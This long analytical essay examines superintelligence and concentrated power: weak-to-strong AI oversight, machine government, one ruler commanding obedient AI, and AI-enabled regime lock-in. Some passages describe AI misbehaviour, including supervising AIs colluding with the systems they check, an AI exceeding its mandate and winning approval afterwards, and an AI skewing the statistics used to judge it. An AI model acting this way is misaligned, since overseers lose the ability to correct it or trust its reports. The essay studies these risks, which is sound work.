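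Barak worries more about partial success than about total failure. A system might be reliable enough for companies to deploy but go badly wrong in rare, unforeseen cases. A commenter replied that a very capable AI with hidden aims might pass every test, giving developers no clear warning before they relied on it. Barak answered that software companies had once neglected security too, and that Microsoft made it a priority only in 2002, after huge scandals. That precedent is encouraging only if early AI failures are small enough to recover from.

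People cannot check superhuman work unaided, so many plans for keeping AI obedient use AI to supervise AI. People would check a model slightly more capable than themselves, which would help them check a stronger one, and so on. Supervisors would have some advantages, since finding a mistake is often easier than doing the work, and a developer could run many copies of them. But errors could accumulate. If each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of preserving what people wanted, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. The supervisors might also miss the same mistakes as the systems they were checking, or cooperate with those systems, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did with one another.

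Chan and colleagues say that reliable oversight by AI is an unsolved challenge and that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in a June 2026 interview that companies' alignment plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence that they would keep working through the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. He thought this transition could come within two to three years, according to a summary of the interview that Reed (2026) wrote for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

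If Barak is right, some human will still hold power, which also worries him. He fears government use of AI partly because he thinks AI can be both superintelligent and obedient, and he wants AI systems in government to put the constitution and other laws first.

### An AI that governs by design

Some writers have considered deliberately giving power to an AI so that no human could abuse it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished between an oracle, which answers questions, a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign, which has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term goals. He warned that even an oracle that worked perfectly might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. A sovereign need not have an operator, but if it had the wrong goals, there might be nobody able to correct them.

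Bostrom's safeguards for AI include limits on what it can do, such as confining it or running it on inferior hardware, and methods of choosing its goals. A sovereign has to act freely, so its safety depends mainly on its goals. Writing moral rules into it, like the laws that govern Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, could preserve its makers' moral errors. A sovereign built in 1750 to enforce its makers' moral views might still be defending slavery. Bostrom preferred what he called indirect normativity, in which the makers give the AI a procedure for working out better values than they could have written down.

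The best-known procedure is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The AI would try to do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky explained the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If you choose box A because you wrongly think the diamond is inside, then in the sense that interests Yudkowsky, you want box B. The AI would apply this reasoning to everyone's wishes, including their moral views, and act where the corrected wishes agreed. Yudkowsky thought stopping the AI from doing something should take less agreement than making it act.

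Under the proposal, the AI would give its makers' wishes no special weight. If a Californian company and the Chinese government both built such an AI correctly, the two systems should reach the same conclusions, so the two sides would have little reason to fight over who built it first. A company that secretly gave its own wishes more weight would destroy this advantage, and outsiders might find the bias hard to detect.

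Someone would still have to decide whose wishes to include, for example whether to count those of small children, future generations or animals. People's wishes might also fail to converge. A devout Muslim and a committed atheist could learn every fact and still want different societies, and their conclusions might depend on the order in which they heard the arguments. The AI would then have to leave many questions undecided or find a way to weigh one group against another. Yudkowsky later advised against trying anything so complicated with the first advanced AI.

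Bostrom considered telling the AI to do what is morally right, or to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes only where morality permits. Both alternatives assume that there are moral facts for the AI to find. They could also lead it to overrule what everyone would still want after careful reflection.

The economist Jakub Growiec's recent vision of a superintelligence acting on humanity's behalf also relies on the idea of an extrapolated will. He thinks humanity has such a will but can never know it completely, partly because new technology changes what people can imagine wanting. He would therefore not give an AI a fixed doctrine such as utilitarianism or a religion, which he thinks would lead to paradoxes if applied without exception. The AI would instead pursue the extrapolated will itself, which people could come to know only gradually. Growiec infers part of its content from how people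 behave. They generally try to gain control over their surroundings by staying alive, gathering resources and learning how things work, so he concludes that humanity would always want to survive and to control its own future.

But a machine ruler would take away much of the control that Growiec thinks people want most. He therefore treats launching one as a gamble, worth taking only if a friendly outcome is likely enough and its benefits large enough. If a bad outcome would do nine times as much harm as a good one would do good, the chance of a good outcome would have to exceed 90%. Growiec expects a few company heads or politicians to make this decision for everyone, under pressure from rivals. He also leaves open whether the extrapolated will would include everyone once the economy no longer needed most people's work.

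### Reasons that citizens cannot check

An AI could choose excellent aims and still have no right to rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Tony Rost, 2026) tests a limited form of machine government against six requirements from political theory. In its scenario, a superintelligence has authority in one field, such as monitoring treaties, and existing governments keep everything else. People can suspend or dissolve the arrangement, which needs their renewed approval at regular intervals. Rost finds that even if the AI sincerely tries to do its job, the arrangement fails four of the six requirements for structural reasons.

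| Requirement | Question | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can others inspect, question and punish it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest its power over them? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
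| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

The test of legitimacy comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a government must be able to justify its power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens can't accept or reject reasons they can't follow. Rost separates this problem from ordinary secrecy. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, although its developer kept its workings a trade secret. Disclosure would have ended that secrecy, but it would not help people follow a superintelligence whose reasoning was beyond any human mind. Rost expects this to be the normal case, because an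 AI limited to reasoning that people could follow would lose much of its advantage.

Rost may be too pessimistic here, since people can often check reasoning that they could not have produced. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Common Dreams reported that the claim was still unverified, but mathematicians can check the proof line by line. Nobody could check a decision to close a port this way, because it would depend on forecasts of what would happen if the port stayed open and on how much weight to give people's jobs against their safety.

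Citizens might judge the AI by its results instead. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do, which is why a patient can sensibly follow a doctor's advice without understanding it. Rost considers this the most promising defence of machine government. But people need an independent way to tell whether the authority is doing well. A superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and it could influence the statistics people used to judge it. If only the AI understood whether those statistics still measured what people cared about, people would have to rely on the AI's own assessment of its success.

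Democracies already give power to experts but keep checks on them. With a central bank, for example, the public can compare inflation with the bank's target, legislators can question its governor, and the government can eventually replace the governor. Each check can work when another fails. If three independent checks each had a 10% chance of failing, all three would fail together only 0.1% of the time. Rost argues that checks on a superintelligence would all depend on people being able to evaluate what it was doing. If people could not, the checks would fail together, and the chance of losing all three might be closer to 10%.

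Non-domination is a stricter standard than good treatment. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Citizens can normally reduce such power by reforming the institution that holds it, but reform could not remove the difference in ability between them and a superintelligence. A legal right to overrule a superintelligence would be of little use if it could stop people from exercising that right. Rome appointed Cincinnatus dictator in 458 BC, and he resigned after sixteen days, once he had dealt with the crisis. Rost notes that Roman society could hold a dictator to his promise to step down, which might not be possible with a superintelligence.

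Several superintelligences might govern better than one. They could examine one another's decisions and explain the mistakes to people, and society would not depend on a single system. Rost suggests this as a remedy for some of the failures but does not analyse it in detail. It would help only if the systems did not cooperate against the people they served.

An obvious objection is that Rost judges a machine by standards from democratic theory, which any ruler far cleverer than its subjects is bound to fail. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards, and that central banks, for example, largely pass the test of accountability. His reply shows that the standards allow some rule by experts, but not that they matter more than the lives a machine government might save. Someone who cares only about outcomes could reject the standards, but would still need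 a way to find out whether the outcomes were good.

### Handing over by degrees

Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, rejected machine rule on 22 November 2026, partly in response to the claimed proof. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wanted technology that gave everyone more agency, but found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than them in every field. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, he, Hendrycks and Schmidt had argued that AI must remain under direct human control and owe people the duties of a professional adviser, including loyalty, openness and obtaining informed consent to important decisions. If his later doubt is justified, meeting that standard requires not building such a system,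 at least until someone finds a way to control it.

Wang added the next day that "this path is not inevitable", as ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported. He noted that Mark Zuckerberg had called for AI companies to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on AI that improves itself. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian agreed with much of the statement, but objected that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein saw no risk that superintelligence was coming, and thought the people who controlled the software were the danger.

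A society could also come to be governed by an AI without deciding to. Rost describes how legislatures that saw an AI govern one field well might reasonably give it another, and then others. In a pandemic or financial crisis, the AI might exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards because it had succeeded. Voters who opposed AI rule could still support each step, since each would solve a problem their own government had failed to solve. To prevent this, Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, emergency rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to decide where the AI's authority ends. That body would need the power to refuse the AI more authority even when the AI would do the job better.

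## How bad would rule by one person or a few be?

If superintelligent machines reliably obeyed one person, everyone else's life would depend on what that person wanted. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls this an unparalleled concentration of power and concludes that plausibly no human can be trusted with it. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, and a pseudonymous writer called cousin_it are among the few who have examined that conclusion closely. They exchanged and revised drafts for about a month in 2026 before publishing their disagreement. Both would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, or that it followed human morality instead of one person's orders, but they disagree about what would happen if somebody built an obedient one anyway.

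### A ruler with no use for people

Cousin_it argues that rulers have usually treated people worse when their power was more absolute and less accountable. His main example is Leopold II, who was a tolerable king to the Belgians while his agents in the Congo killed and mutilated people to get rubber. He ruled both places, so his character cannot explain the difference. But Leopold had more power over the Congolese and also more to gain from abusing them, so the example doesn't show which mattered more.

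A ruler with a machine workforce would not need forced labour. Cousin_it accepts this but compares people under such a ruler to Native Americans, whose land the early United States wanted even though it did not need their labour. Even a ruler with land to spare might prefer other company. Without hating anyone, he could create new creatures that pleased him more, or keep a few people and discard the rest.

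A ruler who meant well could also do great harm if he had strong religious or political beliefs. He might put gay people through conversion therapy, or try to remake everyone, as the Soviet Union hoped to. A wise AI adviser might talk him out of it, but cousin_it expects rulers to refuse any adviser that second-guesses them. He cites the US government's demand not to be restricted by Anthropic's AI. If a ruler's AI flattered him, other people could come to seem less and less real to him.

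Cousin_it thinks several such rulers would be worse than one, because any who spent resources on ordinary people would have less to spend on competing with the others. Herd replies that even a small share of a vastly larger economy would be plenty. If output grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times what the world produces today. Cousin_it doubts that ordinary people would get that 1%, since competition can use up any amount of resources.

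### The case that security improves rulers

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Herd argues that nearly everyone wishes other people more good than harm, and that past rulers did terrible things mainly because they were afraid, greedy or badly informed. A medieval king who lost his throne might see his family tortured, but a ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be safe. He could make his subjects richer than kings just by asking the superintelligence to do it, so even slight goodwill would be enough to make him do so.

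Herd also expects such a ruler to improve. Over decades or centuries, the ruler would hear criticism, ask his AI whether it was fair and get an honest answer. Flatterers have surrounded most dictators, but Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter its ruler only if he told it to, and that the ruler would remember giving that order. Herd concludes that secure power "probably purifies", although competing for power corrupts.

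Herd guesses that there is a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one powerful person gains lasting control of a superintelligence. He puts the chance of a horrible outcome at 1–10% if that person is one of those most likely to gain control. He doesn't derive these numbers from data or a model, and he calls his predictions unreliable. His longest historical example, the treatment of Russian serfs, is based entirely on answers from two AI systems. He still regards rule by one person as less dangerous than giving everyone an AI that could invent new weapons.

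One reader accused Herd of arguing that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader thought a decent person won't hurt others even when it pays, so removing the profit from cruelty would not make a cruel ruler decent. Herd answered that people with weak principles can still have more sympathy than sadism, which is all his argument requires. But the reader's point matters if any temptation remains, and a ruler with unlimited wealth might still want revenge, or sex or admiration from people who did not want to give it.

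### What dictators have done

Dictatorships tend to become more repressive as their leaders take more power for themselves, according to *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* (2020), by the political scientist Erica Frantz and three coauthors. Such leaders may repress people out of fear, since they are more likely than other dictators to end up in prison, in exile or dead when they fall. If so, a ruler whom nobody could overthrow might repress people less. But they may also repress people because they have fewer colleagues who can restrain them. In that case, a ruler who relied on machines might repress people more, because he would have even fewer such colleagues.

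Stalin's later career supports both explanations. By 1939 his purges had made him too strong for his allies to remove. Soviet records show about 680,000 political executions in 1937 and 1938 and about 4,000 in the next two years, although these figures leave out about 22,000 Polish prisoners his police shot in 1940. In 1944 he deported about half a million Chechens and Ingush, and he spent his last months pursuing an imaginary plot by Kremlin doctors. But Stalin could never be sure he was safe, and Herd could fairly say that a man with an honest superintelligence would have known there was no plot.

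Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until 2006, was closer to the ruler Herd imagines. Gas exports paid for his government, and he faced little organised opposition. He gave households free gas, electricity and water, as Herd would predict of a ruler who could afford to. He also renamed one month after himself and another after his mother, and reportedly ordered the closure of hospitals outside the capital. Neither fear nor a need for money explains that order well.

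Herd's claim about ignorance has more support. He says that under dictators, famines caused by mismanagement have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has. In the "Ryazan miracle" of 1959, a Soviet party chief promised to triple his region's meat production and slaughtered so many animals that output later collapsed. By most estimates, China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 15 and 45 million people. The historian Frank Dikötter, who puts the toll at 45 million, attributes at least 2.5 million of those deaths, or about one in 18, to beatings and torture.

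The ratio of famine deaths to deliberate killings is much lower across dictators as a group. If the Chinese famine killed 30 million people and the Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed 6 million, together they killed about three times as many people as the roughly 11 million civilians and prisoners of war Nazi Germany deliberately killed. Including Stalin's and Mao's executions would lower the ratio further. Historians also dispute how far Stalin intended the famine in Ukraine, where his government kept taking grain and prevented starving peasants from leaving.

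In Mao's famine, too, bad information was only part of the problem. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned him in a private letter that the policy was going badly wrong. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against people who shared his doubts, and most of the deaths came afterwards. An honest AI could have given Mao better figures than Peng did, but they would have helped only if Mao had listened.

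Cousin_it draws the opposite lesson from famine. British India had repeated famines, the last of which killed about three million people in Bengal in 1943, and independent India has had nothing on that scale. The economist Amartya Sen argued that democracies with a free press avoid famine because newspapers tell the government that people are starving and voters punish governments that do nothing. A superintelligence could tell a dictator that people were starving, but they still couldn't vote him out, so he would need some other reason to care.

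### Power in the laboratory

Some of the best-known experiments on whether power itself changes people have not held up. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards soon began to abuse students playing prisoners. Thibault Le Texier later found in the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards. When the psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study for the BBC, their guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

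In a 2006 study by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, some people recalled a time when they had power over someone, and others recalled a time when someone had power over them. Each person then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Those who had recalled having power were almost three times as likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people less attentive to others. A replication at about twenty universities, published in 2016, found no such effect.

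*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, describes experiments in which leaders decided how much real money they and their followers earned. Leaders could increase their own pay by choosing options that reduced the group's total. Those with more followers and more options took more for themselves. People who had scored as honest beforehand behaved better at first, but power still corrupted them over time. Nobody could remove these leaders, so fear of losing power cannot explain the result. Greed could explain it, but Herd's ruler would already have all the money he wanted. The sums were also small and the leaders held power for only about an hour, so the experiments are weak evidence of how a ruler would behave over a century.

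A simpler experiment tests Herd's belief that people who give strangers nothing are rare. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to share with a stranger, who has no say. In 2011 the economist Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred papers and found that people gave away 28% on average, but about 36% of them gave nothing. Players lose every dollar they share, whereas Herd's ruler would hardly notice what he gave up. The average is encouraging for Herd, but the third or so who kept everything suggest that many people will ignore a stranger's interests when they have even a small reason to.

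### Who would end up in charge

Herd thinks powerful people have only slightly worse characters than average. Research on ordinary leadership is consistent with his view. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found a correlation of only about 0.07 between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader. If psychopathic traits and power both follow bell curves and have this correlation, about 2.3% of the population would have very high psychopathic traits, compared with about 4% of the most powerful one in a thousand.

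But these studies were mostly of workplaces, and someone who takes over the world is probably unlike most managers. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects such a person to be self-obsessed and more likely than most to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. He agrees with Herd that a ruler would have less reason to mistreat people once his power was secure. How bad the rule would be therefore depends largely on how the ruler gained power. A president whose government took over an AI company during a war might be a fairly ordinary politician, unlike someone who had spent years planting secret loyalties in military software.

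Davidson even leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Developers can reward AI systems for kindness and watch them constantly, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. People are also more prone to sadism and revenge. But if an AI seized power, its training would have failed in at least one important way, and its values might be much stranger than any human's. Davidson bases part of his case on how pleasant current AI systems are, and he admits that future ones may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. He calls the note rough and is not confident in its conclusion.

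Rule by a few people might avoid the worst outcomes. Suppose one candidate in twenty is cruel. A single ruler then has a 5% chance of being cruel, but the chance that cruel people form a majority in a randomly chosen group of five is only about 0.1%. Herd makes a similar argument for small groups, provided the AI will not help any member overthrow the others. Without that condition, the most ruthless member would have the best chance of taking sole control. But plotters choose their partners, so five of them would have more in common than five people picked at random.

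### Waiting for the ruler to become wiser

Herd's optimism depends partly on time. He finds it hard to believe that a ruler would choose a dull or unjust future and never change his mind. One reader thought Herd was assuming that there was some small, constant chance each day that the ruler would ask his AI to help him become wiser. If that daily chance is *p*, the chance that he has asked at least once after *n* days is

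1 − (1 − p)^n

The probability that he asks at least once approaches 1 the longer he lives. If the chance on any given day is one in 10,000, the probability is 31% over ten years and 97% over a century.

But the chance might not stay constant. If it started at one in 10,000 a day and halved every year, as he became more comfortable and his friends more flattering, he would have only about a 7% chance of ever asking to be made wiser. He might also ask for something else first. Suppose that each day he is three times as likely to ask the AI to rid him of doubt for good as to ask it to make him wiser. Then, however long he lives, the chance that he asks for wisdom first is only one in four.

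The reader thought both problems were likely. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and this ruler could make every discomfort disappear. The reader compared him to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never has to grow up. The AI's outlook would matter too, since the AI could lead him towards Confucianism, Christianity or an ideology it had invented, while truthfully telling him that the change would make him happier.

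Herd replied that a ruler's values need not change, because an ordinary person's values would produce good results when combined with enough power and intelligence. The ruler would only have to tell the AI to make people's lives better. This more modest claim does not require centuries of self-improvement, but it makes the outcome depend more on what kind of person the ruler was at the start. An ordinary person's values can also include contempt for a particular religion or indifference to animals.

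Much past moral progress came from wronged groups, such as women and Black Americans, who organised until governments gave way. The ruler Herd describes could ignore such groups, so moral progress would have to come from his own conscience or from his AI.

### The objection to a kind master

Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and his argument applies even if Herd's ruler is generous all his life. Pettit thinks that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. The ruler's subjects could not do this with him, however rich they were. Each would have a reason to flatter him, keep unwelcome opinions private and watch for changes in his mood, because he could end any policy at any time, even one that had made them happy for fifty years.

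Some philosophers reject this idea of freedom. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that how free you are depends on how likely others are to interfere with you, so you are almost entirely free under a master who will almost certainly never interfere. On that view, domination adds nothing to the risks that Herd has tried to estimate. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that most of your neighbours could always join together against you, so if being at someone's mercy makes you unfree, nobody has ever been free. But a majority has to persuade and organise its members before it can act, and some will refuse, while a ruler with obedient machines would only have to give an order.

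Herd has not answered Pettit directly, but he doubts that losing political influence would make people's lives much worse, because voters in a democracy have little say and don't feel they have much. One vote rarely changes anything, but voters together can dismiss a government, and politicians behave differently because they know this.

A ruler who took Pettit seriously could order his machines to enforce the decisions of independent courts, even against himself. He would then be more like a powerful president than a master. Herd thinks a secure ruler is unlikely to bind himself like this, because he would lose some of his freedom. If Herd is right, most of the outcomes he considers good would leave everyone else permanently at one person's mercy.

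### What one person's values would leave out

A future could be pleasant for everyone in it and still be much worse than it might have been. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue this in a series of essays that includes Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, because a civilisation has to get many moral questions right and one serious mistake could lose most of the value. For example, it might create billions of conscious machines that work willingly as servants, in the mistaken belief that this is acceptable. If there were five such questions and a ruler had an 80% chance of answering each correctly, he would have only about a one-in-three chance of getting all five right.

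MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view, held by a surprising number of people who read early drafts of their essay, that even a global dictator would probably work out what was best and then do it. Health and wealth help with almost any aim, which is largely why people now agree that they are good. Once everyone has plenty of both, the aims themselves begin to matter. Someone who thinks that only pleasure counts might fill the future with minds in undifferentiated bliss, which would look like a waste to someone who thinks that people should get what they want. The essay compares people reflecting on morality to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

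Superintelligent advice would correct mistakes about facts and logic, but people who agreed on both might still want different things, a problem that coherent extrapolated volition also faces. The ruler would also have to want to do whatever turns out to be best, and many people are devoted to a particular cause instead. Herd expects most people to end up with roughly the same philosophy, a mixture of concern for everyone's welfare and respect for their freedom. He has no direct evidence for this, because nobody has reflected for centuries with a superintelligence's help.

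In Forethought's essay, the greater hope is trade between people with different values. Suppose that one person in ten has the right values. A ruler chosen at random then has a 10% chance of using all resources well, while ten equally powerful groups would certainly use a tenth of them well. The average is the same. But if one group cares mostly about life on Earth and another about distant galaxies, they can trade and each may get nearly everything it wants, whereas a single ruler would not need to bargain with anyone.

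MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth only 5–10% of the best it could be. This estimate covers all the ways things might go, including those in which many people share power, so it does not measure the harm one ruler would do. The argument also depends on only a narrow range of futures being excellent. Someone who mainly wants people to be healthy, happy and unafraid would think Herd's good outcomes achieved most of what matters, and would worry much more about the 1–10% chance of a horrible one.

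## Could such a regime last indefinitely?

A regime run through loyal AI systems might outlast any government in history, because machines could remove most of the things that have brought governments down. To last for thousands of years, it would have to remove nearly all of them. Writers on AI use the term lock-in for a regime or set of values becoming fixed for a very long time. Some definitions in *What is lock-in* cover any feature of the world that will very probably persist for a very long time, which would include a lasting balance between several despots. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition is narrower, requiring a singleton run by AI whose values do not change.

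### What has ended past regimes

Some regimes have ended soon after their ruler died, as Spain's did within three years of Franco's death in 1975. Others fell because the elite split. In Portugal, for example, army officers overthrew the dictatorship in 1974. Crowds and strikers drove out the ruler in Iran in 1979, and foreign armies defeated the regime in Germany in 1945. Economic collapse helped bring down Suharto in Indonesia in 1998. The Soviet Union ended largely because its leaders lost faith in the system. Most cases involve several of these causes.

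*When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and concluded that a ruler's death rarely leads to a change of regime. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was intact a year later in 87% of these cases, against 43% when the ruler left in any other way. Part of this gap is expected because coups and civil wars often aim to end the regime, and a ruler who dies of natural causes in office has usually already beaten his rivals. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), a scholar of dictatorship put the survival rate at about 80% for regimes where one person held most of the power.

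A regime that would probably survive any one change of ruler may still be unlikely to survive many of them. Suppose a regime changes rulers every 20 years and has an 87% chance of surviving each change. It has about a 50% chance of surviving the five successions in a century, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving the fifty in a thousand years.

Autocracy often outlasts the fall of a regime. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) distinguishes three outcomes when an autocrat loses power: his group keeps control under someone else, elected leaders replace the group, or a different autocratic group takes over, as the clerics did in Iran. Since the Second World War, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies have ended the regime, and more than half of those brought in another autocracy. People can therefore live under despots for centuries even if no one despot's aims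 last that long.

### Caplan's totalitarian world state

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan asks why totalitarian regimes, which try to remake people as well as rule them, had not lasted longer. He argues that reform began because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, and that hardship did not end these regimes. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms snowballed until the Soviet state fell apart.

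Caplan thinks high officials lost faith largely because they could see richer and happier countries. A regime could prevent the comparison by isolating itself, as Albania and North Korea did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and might fall so far behind that its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk. If it stayed open, it would expose its future leaders to the same doubts. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because it could stagnate without anyone overtaking it. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the historical ones, at least until one of them liberalised and made the others look bad.

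Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make such regimes last longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat came from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day screen them out, and life extension could put off a change of leader indefinitely. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had been able to stay in peak condition.

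He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. The estimate rises to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number does not fall. These figures imply that he puts the chance of a single world state at no more than about 20%.

Caplan admits that this is guesswork. His evidence is also thin, because the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that he treats them as roughly one case. He largely dismissed the route through AI as well. Bostrom had suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others, but Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly for long enough. Anyone who thinks a lead of months could be decisive has a reason to put the probability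 above 5%. AI might also let a closed country escape his dilemma without conquering anyone, because machine researchers could keep its technology advancing and contact with other countries would not turn machine officials into reformers.

### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same chance *p* of collapsing each year, the probability that it survives *t* years is

(1 − p)^t

A regime with a 2% risk of ending each year has about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and about one chance in 600 million of lasting 1,000. If the risk is 0.001% a year, it has about a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years but a 37% chance of lasting 100,000. To last indefinitely, a regime would have to keep lowering that risk as it aged.

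Cutting the annual risk of collapse from 2% to 0.001% means reducing it 2,000-fold. If AI removed 90% of the risk, the regime would still face a 0.2% chance of collapse each year and would have only about a one in seven chance of lasting 1,000 years. If AI removed 99%, its chance of lasting that long would be about 82%. A regime could therefore protect itself against coups, strikes and invasion and still fall to something that happens once every few centuries.

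Nobody knows what the yearly risk would be, and this uncertainty makes very long survival more likely than it would be if the risk were known to equal its average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.001% and a 10% chance that it is 2%. The regime then has an 89% chance of lasting 1,000 years, because it is probably the durable kind, which would almost certainly last that long. A known risk equal to the average, about 0.2%, would again give one chance in seven.

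### Values that do not wear out

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) would let an institution pursue fixed aims for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The regime would begin by recording its values in detail, either as text or as a stored AI system that understands them. Digital records can be exact, and the regime can repair errors by comparing several copies and going with the majority. Suppose it keeps three copies, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given point each year. The repair fails only if at least two copies have errors at the same point, which has a chance of about three in a million. With five copies, at least three would need to have errors there, and the chance is about one in 100 million.

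An exact text still needs interpreting, and judges cannot ask the framers of the US Constitution what they would have said about robot armies. A regime with a stored AI interpreter could start it up, describe the new case, take its ruling and then restore it to its original state before experience changed its views. Other AI systems would carry out the ruling in place of officials, soldiers and police. These systems would not grow old, and the regime could check them against the originals and replace any that had changed.

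Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this technologically feasible. They give such an institution a high probability of surviving only once it exists and can defend itself, for instance because most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together. How likely anyone is to set one up is a separate question. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar expects people who gained such power to try to entrench themselves, and thinks they could use their advantage in AI to do it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says such an attempt isn't particularly likely to succeed, because the regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world.

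| Cause of collapse | What loyal AI could change | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler's death | Medicine that extends his life, or stored instructions that need no heir | Accident, assassination, disputes over the instructions |
| Elite splits | No generals or officials in a position to defect | Rivalry among the few people who can change the machines |
| Revolt | Automated police, and no workers whose strike would matter | Hacking and sabotage |
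| Foreign defeat | A large military lead | Rivals with comparable AI or nuclear weapons |
| Economic failure | Machine labour and honest reports | Bad orders that the machines still carry out |
| Change of belief | Officials with fixed aims, and control over what people hear | The ruler's own change of mind |

### What could still bring it down

A regime that couldn't stop other countries from building comparable AI would face weapons similar to its own, and its people could compare their lives with those of people in freer places. Several locked-in regimes might settle into a stalemate, but each would have to avoid a fatal mistake against the others for as long as it lasted. A regime that had already conquered its rivals would not face this danger.

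Exact copying also preserves the founders' mistakes. For example, a ban on all research into engineered viruses, made for fear of terrorists, would leave the regime without a vaccine if such a virus appeared anyway. The founders could avoid this by letting someone amend the instructions, but whoever held that power could also undo the regime. If the first AI systems had slightly different aims from those their makers intended, the regime would go on protecting those unintended aims.

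The machines' aims might drift. Checking a system against a stored original reveals any change in its software, but a system that learns has to change, and researchers cannot yet tell reliably which changes affect its aims. An interpreter that never learns avoids this problem, but after a thousand years it would know only what it was told about the current world, so whoever briefed it could steer its decisions.

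Distance would make such a regime harder to enforce. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a government on Earth could not respond to a revolt in time. Each settlement would need its own copy of the regime's values and its own machines to enforce them. If a million settlements each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of breaking away, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. One breakaway might not matter much, because the same distances would make it hard for the rebels to attack the other settlements.

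Even if medicine stopped a human ruler ageing, he could still die in an accident, a weakness that stored instructions do not have. At the current American rate of accidental death, roughly 0.06% a year, about 55% of people who never aged would survive a thousand years, though a ruler would be better protected than most.

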